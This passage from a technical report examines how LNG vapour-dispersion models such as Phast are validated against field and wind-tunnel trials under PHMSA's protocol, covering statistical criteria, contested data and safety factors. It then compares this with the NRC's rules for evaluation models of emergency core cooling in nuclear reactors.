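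PHMSA's 2010 bulletin had already asked for the maximum at the sensor positions, but developers who tested their own models often used another method, which made their results hard to compare with PHMSA's. Gant and Stewart (2016), in *Update to the LNG Dispersion Model Validation Database*, give several reasons for keeping the agency's method. It allows for the steep change in concentration near the ground and for sensors that did not sit on neat arcs, and it encourages developers to model meandering. It is also precautionary, because a model that appears to underpredict will tend to lead to a larger exclusion zone.

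One method for everyone is better than letting each developer choose, but this method counts some errors that matter little for siting. An exclusion zone has to protect people whichever way the wind blows, so a model that predicts the right distance in a slightly wrong direction would still be useful, even though it could score close to zero on an arc.

### How the reference data can mislead

The sensors were not very accurate. At Maplin Sands, a reading of 5 percent gas could be off by 1.9 percentage points either way, at 90 percent confidence. One type of sensor in the Burro trials had an uncertainty of 30 percent of the reading at low concentrations and 50 percent at higher ones.

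Shifting wind adds to the problem. During Maplin Sands 27 the wind direction ranged over about 44 degrees, with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. A shift of 5 degrees moves a cloud 35 metres sideways at a distance of 400 metres, so the highest reading on an arc may come from the edge of the cloud. In trial 34, Kohout's predictions agreed poorly with the measured maxima, and he thinks the most likely reason is that the simulated cloud missed the sensors. The protocol leaves out Thorney Island 46 because wind shifts left it with too little data.

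In Burro 8, the wind was so light that the heavy vapour spread under its own weight and pushed the moving air aside, until the wind speed inside the cloud fell almost to zero. The cloud also split in two. FEM3, an earlier version of the FEM3A program named in the siting rule, can represent uneven ground, and it reproduced the split. Kohout assumed flat, empty ground and got a single cloud. He suspects that this assumption was partly to blame, and points out that there were buildings and pipes upwind of the pond, in line with the split. A model for open, level terrain could therefore get the shape of this cloud wrong because the site had obstacles and uneven ground.

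Throughout the Burro 9 test, explosions threw mud and water onto the arc of sensors 57 metres away. LNG can boil so suddenly when it meets water that it explodes without burning, which engineers call a rapid phase transition. Pacific Northwest Laboratory considers the data from that arc unreliable, so a model that disagrees with them may be right. For the Coyote trials, Livermore moved the nearest sensors out to 140 metres to protect them. It also dropped the arc at 800 metres, which had produced little useful data, so the later series covers a narrower range of distances.

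Some of the inputs are as doubtful as the readings. The protocol gives Maplin Sands a surface roughness of 0.3 millimetres, but Shell's reports estimate 0.02. For the Falcon trials, the protocol and the original reports agree on 8 millimetres, but Kohout notes that someone looking at photographs of the lake bed could reasonably take it for mud flats, for which handbooks give 0.01. Since rougher ground lowers the predicted concentration, a developer who uses too high a value may wrongly conclude that the model underpredicts.

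FDS underpredicted the concentrations in Falcon 1 and 3, especially near the fence. Kohout's explanation is that the LNG left the pipes with enough momentum to carry vapour over the fence, as photographs show, while in his simulations most of the vapour stayed inside. This seems plausible, but an excessive roughness value would also make FDS underpredict, and the gas readings alone are not enough to distinguish the two causes.

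The clearest mistake was in the BA-Hamburg data. The Health and Safety Laboratory discovered that version 11 of the database had the wrong geometry for the fence experiments while preparing version 12, which Stewart and colleagues issued with a new guide in 2016. *Atmospheric Dispersion Datasets*, a catalogue from ADMLC, a British committee on dispersion modelling, traces the errors to the description of the tests in REDIPHEM, a collection of heavy-gas data from the 1990s. The laboratory could check that description against the original Hamburg report of 1991 and a thesis of 1993.

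FERC and PHMSA had already used the protocol in 2011 to evaluate DEGADIS, Phast and another program, FLACS. The mistake would not have affected a program that ignores obstacles, as Phast does. But a developer whose program could represent fences would have simulated the wrong layout and might have tried to improve a model that was correct. The revision also fixed smaller errors and added readings from individual sensors at Maplin Sands and Thorney Island, along with estimates of the experimental uncertainty.

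### Conditions the trials leave out

Only four of the 15 field trials (Burro 8, Falcon 1 and the two at Thorney Island) come close to the siting rule's standard weather of light wind and class F stability. Thorney Island 47 is the only one with class F throughout, but it released no LNG. Falcon 1 had a fence around the spill, so for a program like Phast, Burro 8 is the only LNG trial in light wind and stable air. That is little evidence of how such a program performs in the weather that determines most exclusion zones, particularly as the Burro 8 cloud was the one that split.

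The trials are also small. The largest, Falcon 1, released 66 cubic metres of LNG in a little over two minutes, and none of the LNG discharges lasted much more than five minutes. The pond at China Lake covered about 2,600 square metres, while the Arkansas tunnel tests, which represent a typical installation, correspond to vapour rising from about 7,500. Pacific Northwest Laboratory expected larger spills to push the wind aside as Burro 8 did, and in a wider range of weather. It concluded that only larger tests could establish how dispersion changes with the size of the spill. Livermore was already planning a facility at Frenchman Flat for spills of 500 cubic metres, more than seven times the volume of Falcon 1.

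Newer experiments cover more substances. The Jack Rabbit II project released chlorine, which tanks hold as a liquid under pressure. If a tank leaks, part of the liquid instantly turns to vapour and forms a jet full of droplets, while LNG at its boiling point mostly spreads into a pool. Gant and Stewart suggested adding chlorine and ammonia trials to the LNG database because export terminals also hold pressurized refrigerants such as propane. DNV's *UDM Validation*, which documents tests of the dispersion model inside Phast, uses Jack Rabbit II to check releases of limited duration but lists it separately from the PHMSA set. The chlorine trials therefore strengthen the case for using Phast on pressurized and toxic releases, but they add little to the evidence on LNG pools in calm air.

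Larger LNG trials would be expensive. The energy company GDF Suez asked Sandia National Laboratories to estimate the cost of a series of spills on land and water. The series would have produced the largest LNG pool fires and vapour clouds of any experiment, according to *Cost Estimate for a Proposed GDF Suez LNG Testing Program* (Blanchat, Brady and colleagues, 2014). LNG trials are also hard to control. Maplin Sands 27, one of the smallest spills in the database, caught fire 88 metres from the release point while Shell was still measuring the cloud.

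## Measuring agreement and setting acceptance criteria

Running a dispersion model on the trials produces a long list of paired concentrations, one measured by a sensor and one predicted by the model. The LNG protocol summarizes these pairs with statistical performance measures. Each measure has an acceptance criterion, a range within which the score should fall.

Chang and Hanna (2004), in *Air quality model performance evaluation*, reviewed ways of scoring such models and found no single best measure, so they recommend using several together. A model is biased if it predicts too much or too little on average. A measure of bias can completely miss scatter, where a model is right on average but wrong at most individual points because its overpredictions cancel its underpredictions.

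### The measures and their limits

In the table, m is a measured concentration, p is the prediction for the same point, and "mean" is the average over all points in a group. X is the distance the cloud travelled before thinning to a given concentration. ln is the natural logarithm, which turns ratios into differences, and exp is its inverse.

| Measure | Formula | Perfect score | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
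| Mean relative bias | mean of (m − p) / ½(m + p) | 0 | −0.4 to 0.4 |
| Mean relative square error | mean of [(m − p) / ½(m + p)]² | 0 | below 2.3 |
| Geometric mean bias | exp[mean of ln(m/p)] | 1 | 0.67 to 1.5 |
| Geometric variance | exp[mean of (ln(m/p))²] | 1 | below 3.3 |
| Fraction within a factor of two | share of points where p/m is between 0.5 and 2 | 100% | above 50% |
| Concentration safety factor | mean of p/m | 1 | 0.5 to 2 |
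| Distance safety factor | mean of predicted X / measured X | 1 | 0.5 to 2 |

The mean relative bias divides each error by the average of the measurement and the prediction. A positive score means that the model underpredicts. If the sensors read 6 percent and the model gives 4, the relative error is 2 divided by 5, or 0.4, so the limit allows a model to underpredict by a factor of 1.5 at every point. The mean relative square error squares the same relative errors so that positive and negative ones don't cancel. Its limit is very loose, because a model that was wrong by a factor of seven at every point would score 2.25 and pass.

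The two geometric measures use the ratio of measured to predicted concentration, so predicting 10 percent instead of 20 counts the same as predicting 1 percent instead of 2. This suits gas clouds, where readings can range from 30 percent near the pool to 1 percent at the last arc. A geometric mean bias of 2 means the predictions are typically half the measurements. The geometric variance combines bias and scatter. A model that is wrong by a factor of two at every point scores 1.6, and one wrong by a factor of three scores 3.3, which is the limit.

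A few predictions close to zero can severely distort the geometric scores, because the ratio of measured to predicted concentration has no upper limit. Relative error, by contrast, cannot exceed 2. Gant and colleagues found this problem with DRIFT, whose narrow cloud sometimes passed between the sensors. The geometric variance was 1.5 when they used the highest prediction anywhere on the arc, and 1.8 × 10¹³ when they used only predictions at the sensors. In the second case, DRIFT still met the criteria for mean relative square error, which was 1.1, and for the share of predictions within a factor of two, which was 54 percent.

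The fraction of predictions within a factor of two of the observed values is the easiest measure to understand, and one bad point has little effect on it. But it doesn't measure how far off the remaining predictions are, or whether they are too high or too low.

The concentration safety factor gives more weight to overpredictions than to underpredictions. A perfect prediction gives a ratio of 1, a prediction of zero gives 0, and a fivefold overprediction gives 5, so a few large overpredictions can hide many underpredictions. A variant of this measure uses the model's concentration at the place where the experimental cloud thinned to the LFL, and divides it by the LFL. The LFL version of the distance safety factor divides the predicted distance to the LFL by the measured distance. Of all the measures, it is the closest to what siting requires.

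Gant and his co-workers credit the limits for the first five measures to the 2007 protocol by Ivings and colleagues. In *Validation of PHAST Dispersion Model as Required for USA LNG Siting Applications*, an account of the first Phast approval, Witlox, Harper and Pitblado (2013) of DNV write that this protocol built on one from SMEDIS, a European project on heavy-gas models. The safety factors came later, after PHMSA asked developers for additional measures in its 2010 bulletin. Slides from a PHMSA meeting list the safety factors among the features that the Health and Safety Laboratory added to the database to meet this request.

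Chang and Hanna suggest that a good model should have a mean bias below about 30 percent and scatter below about a factor of two. The LNG limits are of the same kind but somewhat looser. Both sets of limits describe how well good models perform, not how much error is acceptable when setting an exclusion zone. A model could meet them all and still be least accurate in the weather that determines the size of the zone.

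### A worked example

Suppose a trial has four arcs of sensors, and a model gives the predictions below.

| Arc | Measured | Predicted | Measured ÷ predicted | Logarithm | Logarithm squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 10% | 8% | 1.25 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 100 m | 6% | 5% | 1.20 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 200 m | 3% | 3.5% | 0.86 | −0.15 | 0.02 |
| 400 m | 1.5% | 0.6% | 2.50 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

The logarithms average 0.29, which gives a geometric mean bias of 1.34. Their squares average 0.24, which gives a geometric variance of 1.27. Three of the four predictions are within a factor of two. The mean relative bias is 0.28, the mean relative square error is 0.21 and the concentration safety factor is 0.80. The model therefore meets every criterion for concentration.

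At the farthest arc, however, the model underpredicts by a factor of 2.5. That arc contributes almost nine-tenths of the total in the last column, but averaging it with three good arcs brings the score well under the limit. The far arcs usually matter most for the hazard distance, because the edge of an exclusion zone lies where the gas is thin.

How much the error matters depends on the endpoint. If the concentration falls smoothly between arcs, the experimental cloud thins to 1.5 percent at 400 metres and the modelled cloud at about 280. At the siting rule's 2.5 percent, the distances are about 240 and 230 metres, because the model's concentration is slightly too high on the third arc. A reviewer could not work out these distances from the concentration scores, which is a good reason to calculate them as well.

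### How Phast 8.4 scored

PHMSA's assessment groups the results by type of trial and averaging time. The scores below are for the highest concentration on each arc, and a dagger marks those that do not meet the criterion.

| Measure | Field, short averages | The same without Maplin Sands | Field, long averages | Wind tunnel | Field (long averages) and tunnel together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean relative bias | 0.49† | 0.07 | −0.06 | 0.96† | 0.29 |
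| Mean relative square error | 1.06 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| Geometric mean bias | 2.24† | 1.12 | 0.94 | 2.91† | 1.38 |
| Geometric variance | 15.37† | 1.97 | 1.86 | 3.37† | 2.28 |
| Within a factor of two | 50% | 69% | 55% | 9%† | 39%† |
| Concentration safety factor | 0.85 | 1.15 | 1.43 | 0.36† | 1.06 |

Short averaging times matter most for fire hazards. With all ten LNG trials included, Phast misses three criteria and is at the limit of a fourth. The geometric mean bias shows that measured concentrations were typically more than twice the predictions. The concentration safety factor of 0.85 makes the underprediction look much smaller, because overpredictions in other trials raise the average.

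The last column shows how grouping can hide errors. For long averages, Phast slightly overpredicts the field trials, with a geometric mean bias of 0.94, but underpredicts the tunnel tests by nearly a factor of three. The bias for the combined data is 1.38, which passes even though the model fails badly on the tunnel tests. Only the fraction of predictions within a factor of two of the measurements still shows a problem.

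Witlox and colleagues had found similar underprediction in the tunnel tests with the older Phast, and suspected that inaccurate scaling might be partly to blame. They also mentioned a physical explanation. The predicted clouds were too dilute and slightly too wide, so to conserve mass the model must have made them too deep or too fast. If they were too deep, the model was mixing in too much air at the top. The researchers recommended studying the unscaled experiments to find the cause. PHMSA's tables for version 8.4 still label the tunnel results as scaled, so either explanation remains possible.

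PHMSA also scored the predictions at individual sensors. For long-averaged field trials, the geometric variance was 3.82, only 41 percent of predictions were within a factor of two, and the concentration safety factor was 2.13. All three miss their criteria, though mostly because Phast overpredicted. The agency's statement that Phast met every criterion for long-averaged field trials is therefore true only of the arc maxima.

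### The decision to discount Maplin Sands

Without the three Maplin Sands trials, the geometric variance for short-averaged field trials drops from 15.37 to 1.97 and Phast meets every criterion. PHMSA discounts these trials because the wind varied a lot in speed and direction, which could have significantly affected the measured concentrations, and because the database has no record of the wind over time, so developers have difficulty reproducing it. In support, the agency points out that the wind varied most in trial 35 and least in trial 27, and claims that Phast performed worst in trial 35 and best in trial 27.

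Its own scores contradict the second half of that claim:

| Measure | Trial 27 (steadiest wind) | Trial 34 | Trial 35 (most variable wind) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean relative bias | 1.36 | 1.09 | 1.86 |
| Geometric mean bias | 8.25 | 3.58 | 41.13 |
| Geometric variance | 353 | 6.2 | over 1,000 |
| Within a factor of two | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Predicted ÷ measured distance to the LFL | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

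Trial 35 has the worst concentration scores, but Phast did better in trial 34 than in trial 27 on every measure here except the fraction within a factor of two. Its distance error was largest in trial 27. Witlox and colleagues report that the older version also fitted trial 34 best and trial 27 worst. If shifting wind were the main problem, the trial with the steadiest wind should have given the best agreement. Three trials are too few to settle the question, but they don't support the agency's argument.

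Witlox and his co-workers had blamed the model itself. The older version of Phast divided a pool's lifetime into segments and gave each a constant evaporation rate. For Maplin Sands the segments tended to be long, so the modelled rate was below the real peak and the predicted concentrations were too low. DNV has since replaced the segments with a different method, but version 8.4 still underpredicts all three trials, so there must be another cause too.

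They also report that, according to PHMSA and FERC staff, other models had underpredicted Maplin Sands too, and they take this as a sign that the data may be poor. DRIFT does underpredict trial 27, but agreement between models is weak evidence against an experiment. Phast and DRIFT are both integral models and may leave out the same physics.

The most extreme scores probably come from reading the predictions only at the sensors, which a narrow cloud can miss. Phast's directly calculated distances to the LFL do not depend on sensor positions. They are 19 to 37 percent too short, a serious error but much smaller than the variance suggests.

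Sensor error could explain part of these shortfalls, since readings near the LFL at Maplin Sands were uncertain by almost 2 percentage points. Shifting wind does not easily explain them, because if it carried the most concentrated gas away from the sensors, the cloud reached farther than the measured distance and Phast's error is larger than it appears.

It therefore seems reasonable to give the geometric variance little weight for these trials, but not to ignore the underprediction. PHMSA deserves credit for publishing the scores with and without Maplin Sands, but it discounted those trials while explaining why Phast had missed the criteria. The protocol's designers had left out Thorney Island 46 because of shifting wind before anyone scored version 8.4. They could have set a limit on wind variation at the same stage and applied it to every trial, whether or not that helped the model.

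Leaving out Maplin Sands also distorts the comparison with the older Phast. PHMSA considers the most equivalent comparison to be version 8.4 without these trials (a geometric variance of 1.97) against version 6.6 (1.75), but the version 6.6 score includes them. Version 6.6 had a geometric mean bias of 1.50 for the group, and the seven Burro and Coyote trials could not average that on their own, because Witlox and colleagues give 1.05 or less for all of them except Burro 8 (1.91). The two versions also used different methods of reading the arc maximum, so it's hard to say from these scores which one fits the experiments better.

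Maplin Sands trials 27 and 35 are missing from the distance scores for a different reason. The protocol calculates the model's distance to the LFL from the predicted maxima on successive arcs, and it cannot do so when those maxima don't decrease steadily, as happened in these two trials. The average distance safety factor to the LFL, a reassuring 1.02, therefore covers only eight trials. The medians of 0.96 and 1.09 that PHMSA cited as evidence of public safety appear to cover the same eight, because the short-averaged scores for those trials reproduce both figures.

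### The shortfall in Burro 8

For the ten LNG trials, PHMSA's assessment also lists the distances that Phast calculates directly. The predictions below use short averaging times, and the last column is the predicted distance to half the LFL minus the measured distance to the LFL.

| Trial | Measured distance to the LFL | Predicted distance to the LFL | Predicted distance to half the LFL | Margin |
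|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maplin Sands 27 | 177 m | 113 m | 169 m | −8 m |
| Maplin Sands 34 | 167 m | 136 m | 204 m | +37 m |
| Maplin Sands 35 | 184 m | 136 m | 205 m | +21 m |
| Burro 3 | 190 m | 283 m | 374 m | +184 m |
| Burro 7 | 264 m | 304 m | 417 m | +153 m |
| Burro 8 | 455 m | 191 m | 315 m | −140 m |
| Burro 9 | 406 m | 411 m | 553 m | +147 m |
| Coyote 3 | 206 m | 331 m | 429 m | +223 m |
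| Coyote 5 | 245 m | 341 m | 449 m | +204 m |
| Coyote 6 | 219 m | 369 m | 499 m | +280 m |

In the Burro 8 test, flammable gas reached 455 metres, but Phast predicted 191. Even its predicted distance to half the lower flammable limit (LFL) was 140 metres short of the measured 455, so an exclusion zone based on that distance would not have contained the flammable gas.

Burro 8 had the longest flammable cloud of the seven trials at China Lake, but Phast predicted it would have the shortest. The spills differed in size and rate, so wind was not the only influence. But conditions in Burro 8 were the closest to the siting rule's standard weather, which operators may use only with a model that predicts longer distances in light winds.

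The near-perfect result for Burro 9 is partly luck. Explosions caused brief spikes in the readings at the 400-metre arc, and excluding those spikes reduces the measured distance to 270 metres. Phast's prediction of 411 metres would then be about 50 percent too high.

PHMSA attributes much of the Burro 8 error to the uneven terrain. It adds that Phast met every criterion for individual sensors in this trial, though not for arc maxima. The sensor scores are better because they include places away from the richest part of the cloud, and the model's errors there partly offset the underprediction. These scores give little reassurance about siting, because the richest gas determines how far the flammable cloud extends.

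Terrain cannot explain why the result got worse, since the older version was compared with data from the same terrain. PHMSA compared the two versions at its lower LFL of 4.4 percent. Version 6.6 predicted distances of 242 metres to the LFL and 448 metres to half the LFL, while version 8.4 predicted 207 and 347 metres. The full comparison covers ten trials, but PHMSA counts 17 because it includes seven of them at two averaging times. The agency says the new version predicted a larger cloud in all but one of the 17. The exception is Burro 8 at the short averaging time, the kind PHMSA recommends for flammable clouds.

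DNV is not certain why Phast underpredicts this trial, but it suspects some imprecision in the results and a problem with the new method for pools. Version 8.4 follows a series of imaginary observers that start at the upwind edge of the pool and drift with the cloud. In a very light wind an observer can become almost stationary, so the program keeps adding large amounts of vapour with no forward momentum. If that is the cause, the same problem could occur on flat ground.

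The older version also predicted this trial poorly. Witlox and colleagues report that, on long averages, it underpredicted the concentration on all four arcs by factors of 1.9 to 3.0. At 57 metres it predicted a cloud 85 metres wide, while the measured width was 29 metres. An error this consistent is unlikely to come from one or two bad sensors.

Gas generally travels farther in more stable air, but in DNV's sensitivity analysis, Phast predicted lower concentrations for Burro 8 and Burro 9 as stability increased. Assuming less stable air in the Burro 8 run improved the ratio of predicted to measured LFL distance from 0.47 to 0.69. (These ratios use the protocol's distances, which differ slightly from Phast's own.) PHMSA considers the rule's class F stability generally reasonable or conservative, but these runs suggest that it may not be when Phast models a pool in light wind.

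### Approval with a factor of two

A footnote in the Federal Register bulletin allows a missed criterion to affect the safety factor, which gave PHMSA an alternative to rejecting Phast. The agency instead required a safety factor of two, citing turbulent fluctuations, uncertainty about the source term, dispersion over water, the poor wind-tunnel results, and the results in light wind and stable air. It also cited the sensitivity analysis, in which changing the inputs generally altered concentrations and LFL distances by less than a factor of two.

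The safety factor can apply to either concentration or distance. Witlox and colleagues describe the 2011 approval as applying it to concentration, with half the LFL as the endpoint. In 2023 PHMSA recommended a distance safety factor of at least two, and described this as consistent with the 2.5 percent endpoint in the siting rule. But halving the endpoint doesn't double the distance. For the ten LNG trials, Phast's predicted distance to half the LFL is only about 30 to 65 percent longer than its predicted distance to the LFL.

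Neither version covers Burro 8. Doubling the predicted 191 metres gives 382, which is still 73 metres short of the measured distance. Phast predicts a concentration of only 0.29 times the LFL at the distance where the measured concentration fell to the LFL. Covering that error would take a factor of about 3.4, or an endpoint of roughly 1.5 percent. The half-LFL endpoint also falls slightly short for Maplin Sands 27.

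There is a good case for approving Phast anyway. The half-LFL distance exceeds the measured LFL distance in eight of the ten trials, often by a wide margin. In Coyote 6 it is already more than twice the measured distance, so a safety factor large enough for Burro 8 would require far more land than the evidence from ordinary winds can justify. Burro 8 is also a harsh test for a program designed for level ground. Rejecting Phast would have left operators with its older version, DEGADIS or another approved model, all of which have errors too. If every missed criterion led to rejection, regulators might have no usable model, or developers might adjust their models to fit 40-year-old trials.

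One objection is that the siting rule already requires every operator to calculate the distance to 2.5 percent. If the factor of two means half the LFL, Phast's users get no larger a zone than the rule would require from a model with perfect scores. The same margin also has to cover turbulent fluctuations, uncertain inputs and the known underprediction in light wind, which by itself exceeds the margin in Burro 8.

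The limits on the approval don't help with this either. PHMSA does not warn against using Phast in light wind and stable air, although it gives the model's poor results in those conditions as a reason for the safety factor. It could hardly have excluded them, because they are the rule's standard weather and an approval without them would have been of little use for siting.

The acceptance criteria contributed to this outcome because they apply to groups of trials. With Maplin Sands discounted, the six trials in moderate or strong winds outweigh the one in light wind, Burro 8. PHMSA did look at individual trials and identified Burro 8 as an outlier particularly relevant to its regulations. But no criterion required Phast to pass on the trial closest to its context of use, so the decision depended on how seriously the agency took that one result.

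A safety factor can be matched more closely to the conditions. In his evaluation of FDS, Kohout recommended a factor of two for open ground and a factor of three, meaning an endpoint of one-third of the LFL, where there are obstacles or slopes. These factors depended on the version and settings he tested, including the grid. In *Model Evaluation Report for LNG Dispersion on Fire Dynamics Simulator Version 6.5.3*, an assessment for Sandia under the same protocol, Luketa found that a later version generally overpredicted most of the field releases and the cases with obstructions, without needing a safety factor. The factor, like the scores, should therefore be reviewed whenever the developer changes the program.

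PHMSA could have followed Kohout's approach by setting a larger factor for Phast in light wind and keeping the factor of two in other weather. This would have addressed the known weakness without enlarging zones that are already generous. The larger factor would be hard to choose, however. Burro 8 suggests at least 3.4, but it is a single trial on uneven ground, and the right factor for a large spill on a calm night could be higher or lower.

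## Evidence when the full-scale accident cannot be staged

The gas industry could run larger LNG spill tests if somebody paid for them. Nobody can test a nuclear power plant's emergency cooling at full scale, because that would mean breaking the largest pipe of a working reactor, and the fuel could melt if the cooling failed. Before the plant starts up, the regulator still has to decide whether the cooling would work.

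Most power reactors use water to carry heat away from the fuel, which consists of uranium oxide pellets inside thin metal tubes called cladding. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks and the hot, pressurized water escapes, much of it turning to steam. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first several percent of full power. Emergency pumps and tanks have to return water to the fuel before the cladding overheats. The cladding is usually a zirconium alloy, which reacts with steam when it is very hot. The reaction releases hydrogen and more heat and makes the metal brittle.

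### What the cooling rule requires

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, sets the limits for this accident in section 50.46 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* (eCFR, the government's online edition of the Code). The calculated cladding temperature must not exceed 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (1,204 Celsius). Oxidation must not use up more than 17 percent of the cladding's thickness at any point. The hydrogen produced must not exceed 1 percent of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. The core must keep a shape that water can cool, and the system must keep removing heat for as long as the fuel produces it.

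These limits apply to calculated results, since the accident itself will not be measured. The operator must calculate enough accidents, with pipe breaks of different sizes and in different places, to be sure of including the worst. The breaks range up to a complete break of the largest pipe, with water pouring from both ends. The rule's term for the method is "evaluation model", which covers the computer programs, the input values, the assumptions and the procedure for handling the results. Approval therefore has to cover the operator's choice of inputs as well as the program.

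PHMSA's re-approval thresholds for gas-dispersion programs apply when a developer releases a new version. The nuclear rule also covers errors found in a model already in use. The operator must estimate how much each change or error alters the peak cladding temperature and report it to the NRC at least once a year. If the difference exceeds 50 °F, the operator has 30 days to report it and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action. Differences are added regardless of direction, so a correction that raises the temperature by 30 °F and another that lowers it by 30 °F count as 60 °F and trigger the 30-day report, even though the calculated temperature is unchanged.

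### Prescribed pessimism or a stated uncertainty

When the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, issued the rule in 1974, operators could meet it only by following Appendix K, a list of about 40 features that the NRC requires or accepts in an evaluation model. Some of these features, from eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50*, are below.

| Subject | What the analyst must assume | Effect on the calculation |
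|---|---|---|
| Power before the break | At least 1.02 times the licensed power | More heat in the fuel |
| Decay heat from fission products | 1.2 times the values in a 1971 draft standard | More heat after shutdown |
| Reaction of cladding with steam | A 1962 equation, with no shortage of steam | More heat and hydrogen |
| Emergency water injected early in the accident | Lost, until the outward rush of steam can no longer carry it away | Less water in the reactor |
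| Emergency equipment | The most damaging single failure has happened | Less cooling |
| Water rising through the core at under 1 inch per second | Only steam cools the fuel | Hotter cladding |

An analyst who follows Appendix K does not have to calculate the uncertainty of the result, because the assumptions should push the calculated temperature well above the real one. This makes the work easier to check, but the size of the margin stays unknown, and a pessimistic assumption in one place can hide an optimistic one elsewhere. The NRC's instructions to its reviewers, *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (2005), warn that a conservative formula for heat transfer does not make the whole model conservative.

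Appendix K contains an optimistic formula. Some older models used the Dougall-Rohsenow correlation, published in 1963, to calculate heat transfer when a film of steam separates the hot metal from the water. In some conditions it exaggerates the cooling. Models approved after October 17, 1988 may not use it in those conditions, but older models may keep it until changes or corrections lower the calculated peak temperature by 50 °F or more. The NRC presumably thought the other assumptions left enough margin to offset the error. That is plausible, but Appendix K does not require anyone to measure that margin.

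The NRC (1988) added a second option, citing research done since 1974. Operators may now use a best-estimate model, which describes the accident as realistically as possible. They must compare it with experiments, identify the uncertainties in the method and its inputs, and show a "high level of probability" that the result stays within the limits. The rule doesn't specify a percentage, but analysts usually aim for 95 percent.

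Galial (2011), of the Canadian nuclear regulator, writes in *Safety Analysis Methodology with Assessment of the Impact of the Prediction Errors* that best-estimate analysis takes extensive resources, so analysts usually keep it for cases where the margin from a conservative calculation is in question. Operators therefore tend to analyze the uncertainty in full when they need to recover some margin, and much less often to check whether a comfortable-looking margin is real.

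The extra 2 percent of reactor power in Appendix K allows for errors in the instruments that measure it. In 2000 the NRC made a smaller change to the appendix, letting operators reduce this fixed allowance if they can demonstrate that their instrument error is lower.

### From separate tests to a whole reactor

Regulatory Guide 1.203 sets out how a developer should build and test an evaluation model. The NRC (2006) announced it together with instructions for reviewers, which cover the same topics. A draft standard from the Atomic Energy Society of Japan on extrapolating from tests to reactors cites the guide.

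The developer first states which accident and type of plant the model is for, and which quantities, such as peak cladding temperature, decide whether the result is acceptable. The amount of testing needed depends on the accident. When a pump stops, only a few effects matter, such as friction in the pipes and the pump's inertia, and measurements from real plants may be enough to test them. A large pipe break needs more testing because it involves violent boiling, collapsing pressure and flow in both directions.

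Next, the developer ranks the physical phenomena by how much they affect those quantities, in what engineers call a phenomena identification and ranking table. The phenomena at the top need accurate models and detailed tests, while cruder models will do for the rest. The early rankings can depend heavily on expert opinion, and the NRC admits that they may be subjective, so the developer has to revise them as experiments and calculations come in. If the experts rank an effect too low, nobody will test it thoroughly. NRC reviewers can run their own calculations to check the applicant's rankings.

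In a separate-effects test, experimenters isolate one phenomenon. They might heat a bundle of electric rods as long as real fuel rods, let water rise through it at a known rate and measure the temperature of the metal. Appendix K relies on one such series of tests, FLECHT, which Westinghouse reported in the early 1970s. Experimenters use these tests to measure the error in each part of the model, so the tests should cover the full range of conditions in the accident.

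Parts that work separately may still fail together, for instance because steam produced in the core can hold back the water that is supposed to cool it. Developers therefore also need integral tests, in facilities that reproduce the whole cooling system on a smaller scale. Two of the best-known facilities, Semiscale and LOFT (Loss-of-Fluid Test), were in Idaho. Semiscale had electrically heated rods in place of nuclear fuel and less than a thousandth of a commercial plant's volume. LOFT was a real reactor that produced 50 megawatts of heat, compared with more than 3,000 in a large commercial plant, and its operators imitated a pipe break by opening valves. Testing in facilities of different sizes is useful because a program whose error grows from the smaller to the larger is likely to do worse still in a full-size plant.

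The developer runs all these comparisons with one frozen version of the model, using the same options as the plant calculation. The NRC insists on this because even small changes can alter seemingly unrelated results. Different teams have also predicted the same test in international exercises, sometimes before seeing the measurements.

Data from working plants play only a supporting role. Pumps have tripped and valves have stuck in these plants, but the instruments are installed for operating the plant and usually record too little detail to test a particular part of a model.

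### Showing that the scaling holds

A small facility is useful if the competing effects have about the same relative strength in it as in the reactor. Engineers express this relative strength as a ratio without units, such as the heat the hot vessel walls give to the water divided by the heat from the fuel. The wind-tunnel researchers similarly kept the weight of the gas and the force of the wind in proportion.

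Engineers can seldom preserve every ratio. Suppose they build a vessel at full height, so that gravity drives the water as it would in the plant, but with a thousandth of the volume. Its diameter is then about 32 times smaller. A cylinder's side wall area per cubic metre of water is 4 divided by its diameter, so each cubic metre touches about 32 times as much wall. If the fuel's heat per cubic metre is the same as in the plant, heat from the walls matters far more in the test than it would in the accident.

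The NRC calls this a scaling distortion. Its reviewers accept that designing a facility without distortions is difficult or impossible, so the developer has to identify them and include their effect in the error estimate. The experiments also have to vary enough that the plant's expected behaviour, expressed in the ratios, falls within the range tested. A reactor much larger than any test facility can still fall within that range, so part of the extrapolation in size becomes interpolation.

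### Errors that cancel in a small facility

A scaling distortion can make a faulty program look accurate. For example, a program might overestimate how well steam and droplets cool the fuel, which makes the predicted cladding temperature 100 °F too low at any scale. It might also overestimate the heat that the walls give to the incoming water, which produces extra steam, slows the water down and makes the predicted temperature too high by an amount proportional to the wall area per cubic metre of water.

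| Source of error | Error in the small facility | Error in the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling by steam and droplets | −100 °F | −100 °F |
| Heat from the walls | +100 °F | +3 °F |
| Total | 0 °F | −97 °F |

The program matches the test perfectly. In the reactor, the second error almost disappears because the walls have little influence there. If the program then predicts a peak of 2,120 °F, the real peak would be 2,217 °F, which is over the limit.

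These figures are invented, but the problem occurs in real safety analysis. The NRC's instructions cite a study of large pipe breaks in which the program predicted the peak cladding temperature well but was wrong about how much of the core's volume was steam, one of the main influences on that temperature. According to the instructions, such cases often indicate that somebody has tuned the program to an integral test. The basketball calculation had the same fault, because it used a low value of gravity to make up for leaving out air resistance.

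Developers therefore have to compare their predictions with every important quantity measured in a test, not just the one that decides the licence. In the imaginary case, measurements of steam flow or wall temperature would expose the faults, as would separate tests of each effect. The LNG protocol has much less of this protection because most of its scores are for gas concentration. A dispersion program could predict the right concentration while overestimating both the vapour from the pool and its mixing with air. PHMSA's advice to evaluate the source term separately partly addresses this.

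### What 59 runs can establish

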